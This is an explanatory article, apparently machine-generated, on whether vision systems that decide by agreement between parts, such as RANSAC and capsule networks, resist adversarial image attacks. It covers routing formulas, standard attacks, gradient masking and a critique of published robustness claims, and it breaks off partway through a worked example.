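# Adversarial robustness of vision systems that decide by agreement between parts

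## How vision systems reach agreement, and how images are attacked

An adversarial example is an image altered to make a computer vision system give a wrong answer, often by changes too small for a person to notice. A system's adversarial robustness is how often its answers stay correct on such images. Ordinary image classifiers have little robustness. Most are convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters over the image in successive layers and turn the filter responses into a score for each class. An attacker who can compute how those scores depend on the pixels can usually find a tiny change that makes the answer wrong.

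Some vision systems accept a whole only when its parts agree about it. An eye at a certain place, size and tilt implies a face at a certain place, size and tilt, and so does a nose or a mouth. The picture probably contains a face if the implied faces coincide, and probably doesn't if they differ, even when all the features are present. Each part's prediction of the whole's identity or pose (roughly, position, orientation and size) is called a vote.

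A vision system that decides by agreement between parts may still be vulnerable to altered images, because it computes the parts' votes from pixels that an attacker controls. Unrelated parts seldom point to the same face by accident, which suggests that an attacker would have to corrupt many parts in a coordinated way, but an attacker can try to produce that agreement deliberately.

### RANSAC

The older method of deciding by agreement is RANSAC (random sample consensus). Fischler and Bolles (1981) introduced it in *Random Sample Consensus* to fit a model to data that contain many gross errors. They applied it to the map-making problem of working out where a camera was from its photograph of landmarks with known positions.

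Least squares, the usual tool for fitting, uses all the data at once and picks the model with the smallest total squared error. It works well when every measurement is slightly off, but badly when some are plain wrong (a point that belongs to a different surface, say), because one such point can pull the fit away from all the good ones. In *A RANSAC-Based Approach to Model Fitting and Its Application to Finding Cylinders*, Bolles and Fischler describe the opposite philosophy of starting with as little data as possible and then adding whatever is consistent with it.

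1. Draw at random the smallest number of measurements that fixes a model: two points for a line, three for a circle.
2. Compute the model that those measurements imply.
3. Test every measurement against that model. Those that fit it within a set tolerance are its consensus set.
4. Keep the model if its consensus set is the largest so far, and go back to the first step.
5. When the rounds run out, refit the best model to its whole consensus set, usually by least squares.

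Measurements that fit the true model are inliers and the rest are outliers. The procedure needs a tolerance, which Bolles and Fischler set somewhat above the expected measurement error because the trial model is itself fitted to imperfect points. When they fitted curves through five points, a small shift in one point turned an ellipse into a hyperbola. The procedure also needs a minimum size for an acceptable consensus set, large enough to avoid what they call "accidental alignment", such as a plane through points that really belong to several other planes. They thought this was easy in practice, since far more points usually fit a true model than fit a false one by chance. Cantzler, in *Random Sample Consensus (RANSAC)*, adds the common observation that outliers lie scattered while inliers lie close together, though an attacker has no reason to leave the outliers scattered.

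How many rounds does a run need? Let $w$ be the share of inliers among the measurements, $s$ the size of each sample, and $p$ the wanted chance of drawing at least one sample free of outliers. A single sample is clean with probability of about $w^s$, so $N$ samples in a row all fail with probability $(1-w^s)^N$. Setting this equal to $1-p$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N=\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-w^s)}.$$

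If half the measurements are good ($w=0.5$) and each sample contains four, $N$ must be 72 to give a 99% chance of drawing at least one clean sample. Estimating the fundamental matrix, which relates two photographs of one scene from uncalibrated cameras, takes seven matched points per sample, so it requires 588 samples at $w=0.5$ and about 360,000 at $w=0.2$. Cantzler explains that samples are kept as small as possible because every extra point lowers the chance of a clean draw.

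The term $w^s$ is an approximation. Each inlier drawn leaves one fewer in the pool, so the next draw is a little less likely to yield another. Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, put the exact probability for $n$ measurements in its place:

$$P=\prod_{i=0}^{s-1}\frac{wn-i}{n-i}.$$

With hundreds of measurements, the two values are nearly equal except in hard cases. With 20 measurements, the chance of a clean sample in the example above falls from 6.3% to 4.3%, so a 99% chance of success requires 104 samples, and stopping at 72 gives a 96% chance. In simulated ellipse fitting with 100 points, a fifth of them inliers, Schönberger and colleagues found that the exact rule needed 49% more rounds and raised their accuracy scores by 4% to 6%. They report that the vast majority of RANSAC variants and implementations still use the approximation from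 1981.

In practice, $w$ is not known beforehand, so implementations estimate it from the best model so far and stop once they have drawn enough samples for that estimate. A large consensus set therefore ends the search early, whether its model is true or false. The formula gives only the probability of drawing at least one clean sample. For the right model to win, there must also be no false model with a larger consensus set, and an attacker who can coordinate the outliers may be able to create one.

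### Capsule networks and dynamic routing

Capsule networks build a search for agreement into a neural network. They were developed partly in response to a known weakness of convolutional networks. If the eyes, nose and mouth of a face are shuffled, a typical convolutional network will often still label the picture a face. *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) calls this the Picasso problem. A capsule is a group of neurons whose joint output encodes whether an entity is present and what its properties are, including its pose.

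Many later variants descend from the design in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017). Its input is a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection. The network first applies two ordinary convolutional layers. It divides the output of the second into 1,152 groups of eight numbers (32 types of capsule at each point of a 6 by 6 grid). These groups are the primary capsules, which stand for parts. The next layer has ten digit capsules, one per class, of 16 numbers each. Nobody labels the parts, so training alone determines what each primary capsule responds to, and it need not be anything a person would recognise as a part of a digit.

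Write $u_i$ for the output of primary capsule $i$. Its vote for digit $j$ is a matrix product,

$$\hat u_{j|i}=W_{ij}\,u_i ,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is a matrix that training has fixed and that encodes how this part relates to that whole. Every primary capsule votes for every digit, so one image produces 11,520 votes. Routing by agreement then settles how much each vote counts. It starts with a score $b_{ij}$ of zero for every pair of part and whole, and repeats three steps:

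$$c_{ij}=\frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})},\qquad s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i},\qquad b_{ij}\leftarrow b_{ij}+v_j\cdot\hat u_{j|i}.$$

The $c_{ij}$ are the coupling coefficients, the weights of the votes. Those of one part sum to 1 across all the wholes, so the wholes compete for each part. The vector $s_j$ is the weighted sum of the votes for whole $j$. Between the second step and the third, a squashing function turns $s_j$ into the output $v_j$ of the digit capsule:

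$$v_j=\frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}.$$

This keeps the vector's direction and forces its length below 1. A sum of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, and a sum of length 3 becomes 0.9. The scalar product in the third step is large when a vote points the same way as the current output, and it raises that vote's weight for the next round. Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds.

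For example, suppose that three parts vote for two possible wholes, A and B, and that each vote is a pair of numbers. All three votes for A are (2, 0). The votes for B are (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73), which cancel out. In the first round, every coupling coefficient is 0.5. The weighted sum for A is (3, 0), which squashes to a length of 0.9, and the sum for B is zero. Each vote for A therefore gains 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 in its score, and its coupling coefficient rises to 0.86 in the second round and 0.98 in the third. Capsule A ends with a length of 0.97 and capsule B with zero, although the votes for B were just as long.

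The length of each digit capsule's output represents the probability that the digit is present, and the network predicts the digit with the longest output. The ten lengths need not sum to 1, so the network can detect two digits in the same image. Training minimises a margin loss, which penalises outputs shorter than 0.9 for digits in the image and outputs longer than 0.1 for absent digits.

*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) lists five differences between a capsule network and a common convolutional network: the matrices that produce the votes, the routing, the squashing function, the margin loss, and an extra sub-network that rebuilds the input image from the capsule of a single class. If a capsule network resists an attack that defeats a convolutional network, agreement between parts is therefore only one possible reason.

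### Routing by expectation-maximisation

A year later, in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) replaced most of their earlier design, citing three faults. First, it used a vector's length as a probability, which required a squashing function they had no principled reason to choose and prevented the routing rounds from minimising any sensible quantity. Second, it measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which levels off near 1 and so hardly separates good agreement from very good agreement. Third, it needed a matrix of 256 learned numbers to turn one 16-number pose into another, whereas arranging the pose as a four-by-four matrix reduces this to 16.

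In the new design, each capsule has a 4×4 pose matrix $M_i$ and a separate activation $a_i$ for the probability that its entity is present. A vote is again a product, $V_{ij}=M_iW_{ij}$. The pose matrix comes first so that votes that agree still agree after the camera moves. A camera move that changes every part's pose from $M_i$ to $TM_i$ also changes every vote from $V_{ij}$ to $TV_{ij}$.

To find the agreement, Hinton and colleagues adapted expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting several bell-shaped clouds, or Gaussians, to a set of points. Each possible whole is a Gaussian, and each vote is a point in 16 dimensions. Every whole has its own matrices, so the points lie in different places for each Gaussian, unlike in ordinary clustering. The procedure begins by dividing each part equally among the wholes, then alternates between two steps.

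In the M-step the current assignments $R_{ij}$ stay fixed, apart from a multiplication by $a_i$ so that absent parts carry no weight. For each whole $j$ and each dimension $h$, the procedure computes the weighted mean and variance of the votes:

$$\mu_j^h=\frac{\sum_i R_{ij}V_{ij}^h}{\sum_i R_{ij}},\qquad (\sigma_j^h)^2=\frac{\sum_i R_{ij}\,(V_{ij}^h-\mu_j^h)^2}{\sum_i R_{ij}}.$$

The means together form the pose of the whole. The spread determines its activation:

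$$\text{cost}_j^h=(\beta_u+\log\sigma_j^h)\sum_i R_{ij},\qquad a_j=\text{logistic}\Big(\lambda\big(\beta_a-\sum_h\text{cost}_j^h\big)\Big).$$

In the E-step the Gaussians stay fixed and the assignments change. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability density of part $i$'s vote under the Gaussian of whole $j$, the new assignment is

$$R_{ij}=\frac{a_j\,p_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k\,p_{ik}}.$$

A part thus shifts its weight towards wholes that are active and whose cluster lies close to its vote.

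The formula for $a_j$ comes from the idea of description length, here the length of the shortest description of all the parts' poses. One way to describe the poses is to write out each one separately, at a fixed length per part. Another is to state that a certain whole is present, give its pose, and then record only how far each part deviates from what that whole implies. Stating the whole adds some length, but the total is shorter when the deviations are small. The more length this saves, the more active the whole becomes. The constants $\beta_u$ and $\beta_a$ represent the length per separately described part and the length added by stating the whole, and both are learned in training. The factor $\lambda$ rises from round to round and makes the decision sharper.

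Unlike the cosine, this cost keeps falling as the votes get closer together. Halving the spread of a cluster in all 16 dimensions lowers the cost by about 11 units (16 times the natural logarithm of 2) for each vote that belongs fully to the cluster. The number of routing rounds also affects accuracy. On unaltered test images from smallNORB, a set of paired photographs of toys in five classes, Hinton and colleagues measured an error of 9.7% with one round, 1.8% with three and 3.9% with five.

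### How routing differs from sampling

RANSAC and the two kinds of routing all search for a cluster of agreeing votes among votes that don't agree. They all rely on the fact that unrelated votes rarely agree by chance. If two unrelated votes had one chance in ten of matching on any single number, and the numbers were independent, the votes would match on all 16 about once in $10^{16}$ cases. So a tight cluster is strong evidence for a whole, as long as a false cluster could arise only by chance.

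RANSAC and routing search for agreement quite differently. RANSAC draws random samples and either includes a measurement in the consensus set or excludes it, with every included measurement counting equally. Routing uses no randomness and never fully excludes a vote, because its weights can become small but don't reach zero. In the 2017 version, longer votes also count for more than shorter ones, both in the sum and in the scalar product.

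Another difference is that RANSAC starts afresh hundreds of times, each time from a handful of measurements, whereas routing starts once, from an average that weights every vote equally, and then refines it. That first average includes all the outliers, and Bolles and Fischler wanted to avoid averaging unchecked data in this way. Learning partly compensates for this, because training can adjust routing's matrices so that votes for absent wholes are too spread out to form a cluster on ordinary images.

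The most important difference for an attacker is in the gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes with each input. Every step of routing is smooth. Hinton and colleagues train their network by computing gradients backwards through all the rounds, and anyone with a copy of the network can continue the same computation down to the pixels. RANSAC's count of inliers changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and is no use to an attacker. This makes RANSAC hard to attack using gradients, but it doesn't make it safe.

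### What an attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a description of the changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Researchers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and write $\delta$ for the adversarial perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. Three kinds of limit on $\delta$ are common.

An $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to any single pixel, $\max_k|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon$, so the attacker may alter every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. An $L_2$ limit caps the overall size of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_k\delta_k^2}\le\varepsilon$, so the attacker may concentrate it on a few pixels or spread it thinly. The same $\varepsilon$ allows a much larger overall change under an $L_\infty$ limit. For example, on a digit of 784 pixels, an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1 allows a perturbation with an $L_2$ size of 2.8.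 A patch attack may change pixels by any amount, but only within one small region, like a sticker placed on the scene.

In a system that decides by agreement, a faint perturbation spread over the whole image reaches every part and can shift every vote slightly. A patch reaches only the parts that the system computes from the patched region, but it can shift those parts' votes much further.

A white-box attacker has the complete model and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker lacks the complete model. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023), a study of attacks on robots that pool their perceptions, distinguishes black-box attackers who query the target from those who work on a substitute model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial image on a substitute and then shows it to the target. Black-box attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. A targeted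 attack aims at one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack aims at any wrong class. The usual score under any threat model is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under the attack.

### The standard attacks

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss $L(x,y)$, which measures how badly the output for image $x$ fits the true class $y$. Most attacks hold the weights fixed and adjust the image to raise the loss.

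The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) moves each pixel by the full amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the $L_\infty$ limit could raise it more, and the small effects of changing each pixel would add up. Real loss functions are curved, so the linear approximation becomes less accurate as $\varepsilon$ grows. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each.

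Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the attack that most evaluations rely on. In its $L_\infty$ form it repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ puts any pixel that has strayed too far back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, and inside the valid range. BIM and PGD are nearly the same thing under this limit. The practical difference is that PGD usually begins at a random point within the limit, and a careful tester runs it from several such points. Under an $L_2$ limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation when it gets too large.

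Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works, and don't start from a fixed limit. The attack named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x+\delta)-Z_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, $t$ is the class the attacker wants, and $\kappa$ sets how clearly that class must win. The attacker searches for a suitable value of the constant $c$. A capsule network has no raw scores of the usual kind, so its attacker has to substitute something else, such as the lengths of the class capsules.

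DeepFool also searches for a small perturbation, and it treats the network as linear near the current image. When there are two classes and the sign of a score $f(x)$ gives the class, the shortest step to the approximate boundary is $-f(x)\,g/\|g\|_2^2$, where $g$ is the gradient of $f$ at $x$. The attacker takes this step, recomputes the score and gradient, and repeats until the class changes. With more classes, each step goes to the boundary that is nearest under this approximation.

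AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

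These attacks also supply the best-known defence. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training images with adversarial ones, which the trainer generates afresh as the weights change:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack, usually a few steps of PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights $\theta$. According to Li and colleagues, this method needs more computation, sometimes reduces accuracy slightly, and protects poorly against kinds of attack that the training did not include.

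### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

An attack can fail because no adversarial image exists within the limit, or because the gradient points the search in the wrong direction even though adversarial images exist nearby. Researchers call the second case gradient masking, and many defences that looked strong at first later failed because of it.

Gradient-based attacks can fail on capsule networks even when the networks are not robust. The margin loss is zero once the correct capsule is longer than 0.9 and all the others are shorter than 0.1, and its gradient is then zero as well. A tester who ran FGSM on that loss would get the original image back and record a success for the defence. PGD would do little better unless its random start landed where the loss was above zero. The squashing function also shrinks the gradient. Its output length changes with its input length $r$ at a rate of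 $2r/(1+r^2)^2$, which is at most 0.65, but only 0.06 at $r=3$ and 0.002 at $r=10$. A confident capsule therefore passes on very little gradient, even when its confidence is easy to overturn.

Something is wrong with an evaluation if FGSM beats PGD, because more steps should never make an attack weaker. Something is also wrong if a transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack on the same model, if random search finds adversarial images that gradient-based attacks missed, or if accuracy stays well above zero when the attacker may change the pixels without limit. Hinton and colleagues were aware of the danger of masking and checked their network's gradients for numerical problems, but such a check can rule out only some causes of masking.

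A defence has to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed specifically for that defence. Against a capsule network, the attacker would replace the margin loss with one that doesn't go flat, compute gradients through every round of routing, and perhaps target the votes or the coupling coefficients directly. Against RANSAC, the attacker could compute gradients using a smooth approximation of the inlier count, and average over many random draws so that the perturbation isn't tuned to just one. If the system also rejects suspicious images, such as those it cannot reconstruct well from the winning capsule, the attacker adds that test to the loss and tries to pass it.

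Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on images where the tested attacks failed. Certified accuracy avoids this uncertainty by counting only images for which someone has proved that no attack within the stated limits can change the correct output, but such proofs are hard to obtain and tend to cover small limits. Gu and colleagues left adversarial attacks out of their experiments on capsule networks, saying that the arms race between attack and defence made it difficult to reach a solid conclusion.

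## The view that agreement between parts resists attack

Many capsule researchers have believed that a network which looks for agreement between parts is harder to fool than one which doesn't. Gu and colleagues described this belief as widespread in a 2021 paper that disputed it. The belief rests on an argument about coincidences and on experiments that Hinton and colleagues published in 2018 along with EM routing.

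### The argument from coincidence

Hinton and colleagues describe their network as doing "high-dimensional coincidence filtering". An ordinary unit in a neural network compares one incoming vector with a weight vector that training has fixed. A capsule compares several incoming predictions with one another. They offer this as an account of how to recognise objects, and report resistance to attack separately, as an experimental finding. Put together, the two suggest an argument of four steps:

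1. A vote is a point in a space of many dimensions. The pose of a rigid object takes six numbers (three for position, three for orientation), and a vote in the EM network has 16.
2. Votes from unrelated parts rarely land close together in such a space.
3. A tight cluster of votes is therefore good evidence that the object is really there.
4. So a small change to the pixels should not produce a tight cluster for an object that isn't there.

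Suppose again that unrelated votes have an independent 1 in 10 chance of agreeing on each number. Two of them then match on all six numbers of a pose one time in a million. A matching pair isn't enough evidence on its own, because 1,000 votes make about 500,000 pairs, and an accidental match would turn up in roughly every second image. But three votes would coincide by accident in only about one image in 6,000, and four in about one in 24 million. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026), which builds capsules into a different kind of classifier, states that an accumulation of agreeing votes "can not be a coincidence".

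EM routing also rules out at least some of the ways in which small pixel changes could add up. Attacks on ordinary networks work largely through such accumulation. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) explains that many small, aligned perturbations can jointly cause a large change in the output. For example, if a unit has 1,000 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, moving every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by 1. In EM routing, the activation of a whole depends on how far its votes are spread, and moving all of them by the same amount does not change the spread. Such a shift changes the estimated pose but not the probability that the object is present. To change that probability, an attacker has to move the votes relative to one another.

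### What changes when an optimiser chooses the votes

The one-in-a-million figure applies to independent votes. Every vote depends on the same pixels, and an attacker computes those pixels so that the votes fall where the attacker wants them. Unrelated votes rarely coincide in a space with so many dimensions, but that doesn't apply to votes an attacker has coordinated.

A hypothetical example shows how much attacks weaken the third step. Suppose that a real object produces a tight cluster 90% of the time, and that chance produces one in a millionth of the images without the object. Seeing a cluster then multiplies the odds that the object is present by 900,000. If someone attacks one in a hundred of the images without the object and succeeds half the time, false clusters appear in about 0.5% of those images, and the multiplier falls to about 180. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 before seeing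 the cluster, they become 900 to 1 in favour of the object without the attacks, but about 5.6 to 1 against it with them. Adding dimensions to the votes would make chance clusters even rarer, but it wouldn't reduce the 0.5% unless it also made attacks fail more often.

Requiring votes to agree on more numbers hinders blind guessing far more than it hinders an attacker with gradients. Someone who tried images blindly would need about a million attempts to match two votes on six numbers, and $10^{16}$ to match them on 16. An attacker with gradients knows which way to push each number, so each extra number adds a condition to satisfy instead of multiplying the attempts by ten. For $k$ votes to coincide in $d$ dimensions, $(k-1)d$ equations must hold, which is 784 for fifty votes of 16 numbers. The network that Hinton and colleagues built takes a pair of 32 by 32 pixel images, so the attacker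 has 2,048 pixel values to adjust. If the votes responded linearly to the pixels, there would generally be many solutions, and the attacker could pick the one that changes the image least.

By this count, the low probability of chance agreement is no reason to expect the attacker to fail. The count doesn't refute the fourth step, because the smallest solution might still exceed the attacker's limit. That depends on how strongly the votes respond to the pixels, which only experiments on a particular network can show.

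The argument also overlooks attacks that scatter the true cluster instead of forging a false one. An untargeted attacker only needs the network to be wrong, and scattering the votes for the correct class can achieve this. Most ways of moving 50 votes that agree will make them agree less, so the high dimension that makes accidental agreement rare also makes agreement easy to lose. The network still outputs the class whose capsule is most active, even if that activity is weak, unless its designers allow it to abstain.

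### The experiments on smallNORB

The experimental half of the case uses smallNORB, a collection of toy photographs on which Hinton and colleagues had tested different numbers of routing rounds. It contains aeroplanes, cars, trucks, humans and animals, with ten toys of each, all matte green so that colour can't be used to tell them apart. The training images show five toys of each class, and the test images show the other five. Each set has 24,300 stereo pairs, covering 18 directions, 9 camera heights and 6 kinds of lighting.

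The capsule network has one ordinary convolutional layer, a layer of primary capsules, two more capsule layers and five class capsules, with about 310,000 learned parameters. Hinton and colleagues compared it with a convolutional network of 4.2 million parameters, which they chose after an extensive search over layer sizes and learning rates. That network has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The capsule network misclassified 1.8% of unaltered test images, compared with 5.2% for the convolutional network.

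Hinton and colleagues used FGSM for most of the attacks because it has only one setting, $\varepsilon$, and because it uses only the gradient's sign, which makes it easy to compare networks with gradients of very different sizes. In the untargeted attack, a small $\varepsilon$ reduced the convolutional network's accuracy much more than the capsule network's. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 brought the convolutional network well below 20%, the score of random guessing among five classes, while the capsule network never fell below that level. They also ran a targeted attack towards each of the five classes and averaged the success rates, which were again lower for the capsule network. BIM produced the same ranking. They published these results as curves, without a table of accuracies.

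The floor at 20% gives some reason to trust the capsule network, since the attack apparently could not do worse than reduce it to guessing, but it also gives some reason to doubt the attack. An attacker who may change the pixels a great deal can always turn a picture of a truck into a picture of a car, so a strong attack with a large enough $\varepsilon$ should drive any classifier's accuracy towards zero. We would also expect accuracy to level off at chance if the perturbation acted like heavy noise, destroying the information in the image without steering the network towards a wrong answer. FGSM can do that to a network with a strongly curved loss, because it takes one long step in a direction that was only right at the start.

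The comparison also doesn't establish why the capsule network did better, because the two networks differed in size by a factor of more than 13, in their layers and in their accuracy before any attack. In a separate test of recognition from new viewpoints, Hinton and colleagues did control for accuracy. They trained both networks on a third of the camera directions and stopped training the capsule network when its error on those directions matched the convolutional network's, at 3.7%. On the other directions, the capsule network's error was 13.5% and the convolutional network's was 20%. This is good evidence that the votes capture something about geometry that carries over to unseen views. For the attacks, they used a fully trained network and did not match accuracy, so those results are weaker evidence of what caused the difference.

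### An advantage that disappears under transfer

Hinton and colleagues also computed adversarial images on a convolutional network and showed them to the capsule network and to a second convolutional network. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second convolutional network.

An advantage that appears only in white-box attacks may be a sign of gradient masking. In the white-box test, each attack used the target network's own gradient. In the transfer test, both networks faced images made with a third network's gradient, and the difference between them disappeared. One explanation is that the capsule network has about as many adversarial images nearby as the convolutional network, but its own gradient is a poor guide to them. The transfer test should, if anything, have favoured the capsule network, because adversarial images tend to transfer best between networks of similar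 design, and the source and the other target were both convolutional.

The weakness of transferred images could also explain this result. They usually do less damage than white-box attacks, so they may fail to separate two networks that a stronger attack would. Comparing two attacks on the same network is more informative. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) reports such a comparison for networks that replace a stack of layers with a differential equation. At the largest perturbation in that study, a direct PGD attack on the regularised network left 64.9% accuracy on handwritten digits, while images transferred from an unregularised network left 89.3%. The direct attack did more damage, as expected, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out masking. Hinton and colleagues did not report this comparison for the capsule network.

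They did look for masking in another way, by counting the zeros in the gradient with respect to the image. The capsule network had a smaller share of zeros than the convolutional one. Its gradients were also smaller by two orders of magnitude, compared with 16 orders in a supposed defence that Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge examined in 2017. Gradients 16 orders smaller can vanish in the computer's rounding. A factor of 100 does not weaken FGSM, which discards the gradient's size.

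So the check deals with numerical failure, and it makes a flat loss an unlikely explanation for this network. It doesn't deal with a gradient that is of normal size and points the wrong way. Take a loss that depends on a single pixel change $t$ as

$$L(t)=t-0.1\sin(20t),$$

with $|t|\le 0.2$. The overall trend is upwards, and the attacker's best choice is $t=0.2$, where the loss is 0.28. But the slope at $t=0$ is −1, because of the ripple. FGSM follows the slope to $t=-0.2$, where the loss is −0.28, so the attack has made the network more accurate. BIM with small steps stops near $t=-0.05$, at the top of the nearest ripple, with a loss of 0.03. Neither attack meets a zero gradient or a tiny one at the start, and both miss an adversarial change that was there all along. Several rounds of routing stacked between several layers could plausibly give a loss this kind of shape, though nobody can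 tell from the two statistics whether they did.

Later results on capsule networks are mixed. *RobCaps* (2023) reports that a deep capsule network keeps its advantage over a convolutional one on transferred adversarial images, while *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) concludes that capsule networks are as easy to fool as convolutional ones.

### The view in recent work

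The belief has persisted despite these doubts. In her doctoral thesis, *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction*, Sabour (2025) writes that capsule networks are robust to viewpoint changes and adversarial attacks "as a result of their architecture". She was the first author of the dynamic routing paper, so this is about as authoritative a statement as the view has. But the statement is older than the thesis, because the chapter appeared as a conference paper in 2021 and she explains that she did not significantly rewrite the chapters. She calls only the ability to generalise to new viewpoints inherent to the design, and the smallNORB results are much better evidence for that.

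The idea has also been applied beyond images. *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) combines sources such as financial news and elevation maps, and attributes robustness to routing by agreement because it gives low weight to noisy signals that agree with little else. The paper states that no part–whole geometry links these sources. The coincidence argument therefore doesn't apply, because it needs a fixed relation that real parts must satisfy and unrelated ones would satisfy only by luck. Routing by agreement can still reduce the effect of noise, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that agrees with the other signals.

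A recent capsule design does come with attack results. Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MSPCaps*, extract features from an image at three scales, cut each feature map into patches, and turn each patch into a capsule. Their version of routing has no rounds. It compares the vote of each coarse capsule with the votes of the finer capsules that cover the same area, and sets the coupling coefficient by the best match among them:

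$$c_{jk}=\text{softmax}\left(\max_{m}\frac{\hat u^{(1)}_{j|m,k}\cdot\hat u^{(2)}_{j|k}}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $\hat u^{(2)}_{j|k}$ is the vote of coarse capsule $k$ for whole $j$, $\hat u^{(1)}_{j|m,k}$ is the vote of the $m$-th finer capsule in the same area, and $d$ is the length of a vote. In the standard configuration, four finer capsules cover each coarse one at the first stage. A single good match among the four is enough to raise the score, which is a much weaker condition than agreement among many parts.

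Hu and colleagues attacked a large and a tiny version of the network, along with the original 2017 capsule network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used FGSM and ten steps of BIM. The large version's accuracy stayed high as $\varepsilon$ grew. The tiny version became less accurate than the 2017 network once $\varepsilon$ passed 0.01, which is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1.

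Attacks like these prove that a model is vulnerable when they succeed, but their failure is much weaker evidence that it is robust. FGSM tries one perturbation out of an enormous number, and iterative attacks can succeed much more often. In *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025), FGSM succeeded in 76% of cases against an undefended convolutional network, BIM in 99.5% and PGD in all of them. Whether ten steps are enough depends on the model, so a tester has to run a longer attack to find out. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a different family of networks, found little change between 10 and 50 steps of PGD. In *SHIELD* (2025), on networks that learn a series of tasks, accuracy dropped noticeably over the first 10 to 25 steps before it levelled off.

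More steps would not help an attack if the gradient were zero, which may have been the case here. Hu and colleagues trained their network with the margin loss, which has a gradient of zero once an image is classified confidently enough. If they also attacked that loss, neither FGSM nor the ten steps of BIM, which has no random start, would have changed such an image. A larger network is likely to be this confident more often, which would make it look more stable. They don't say which loss they attacked, and they report no transfer attack or other test for gradient masking.

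Even taken at face value, the curves don't suggest that agreement causes resistance to attack. The tiny version uses the same kind of routing as the large one, with about a thirtieth as many learned parameters. It was much more accurate than the 2017 network on unaltered images (88.7% versus 74.9%) but less accurate under attack. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its small size. They also built both versions with the 2017 routing for a comparison on unaltered images, but the attack results don't include those networks or an ordinary convolutional network of similar size.

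## The view that an attacker can steer the votes

The opposing view is that one perturbation can move all the votes together, because they all depend on the same pixels. The routing formulas give the same result whether an object or an attacker produced the agreement.

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the vote of part $i$ for whole $j$ changes as

$$\hat u_{j|i}(x+\delta)\approx\hat u_{j|i}(x)+W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x}\,\delta ,$$

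where $\partial u_i/\partial x$ is the table of rates at which the part's capsule responds to the pixels. The same $\delta$ appears in all 11,520 votes of the 2017 network. Each of its primary capsules depends on a patch of 17 by 17 pixels, because two layers of 9 by 9 filters come before it. These patches overlap so much that each of the 49 pixels in a central 7 by 7 block feeds all 1,152 primary capsules.

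The 2017 network compares the lengths of ten class capsules, so an attacker only has to make a wrong capsule longer than the right one and doesn't need to make any votes coincide exactly.

### A worked example

Suppose four parts each vote for two classes, one true and one false, and each vote is a pair of numbers. The votes for the true class are all (1, 0). The votes for the false class are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which add up to (0, 0).

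On the unaltered image, every coupling coefficient starts at 0.5. The weighted sum for the true class is (2, 0), which the squashing function reduces to a length of 0.80, and the false class has length zero. The first routing update strengthens the true class, as routing's designers intended, raising its coupling coefficients to 0.69 and its length to 0.88.

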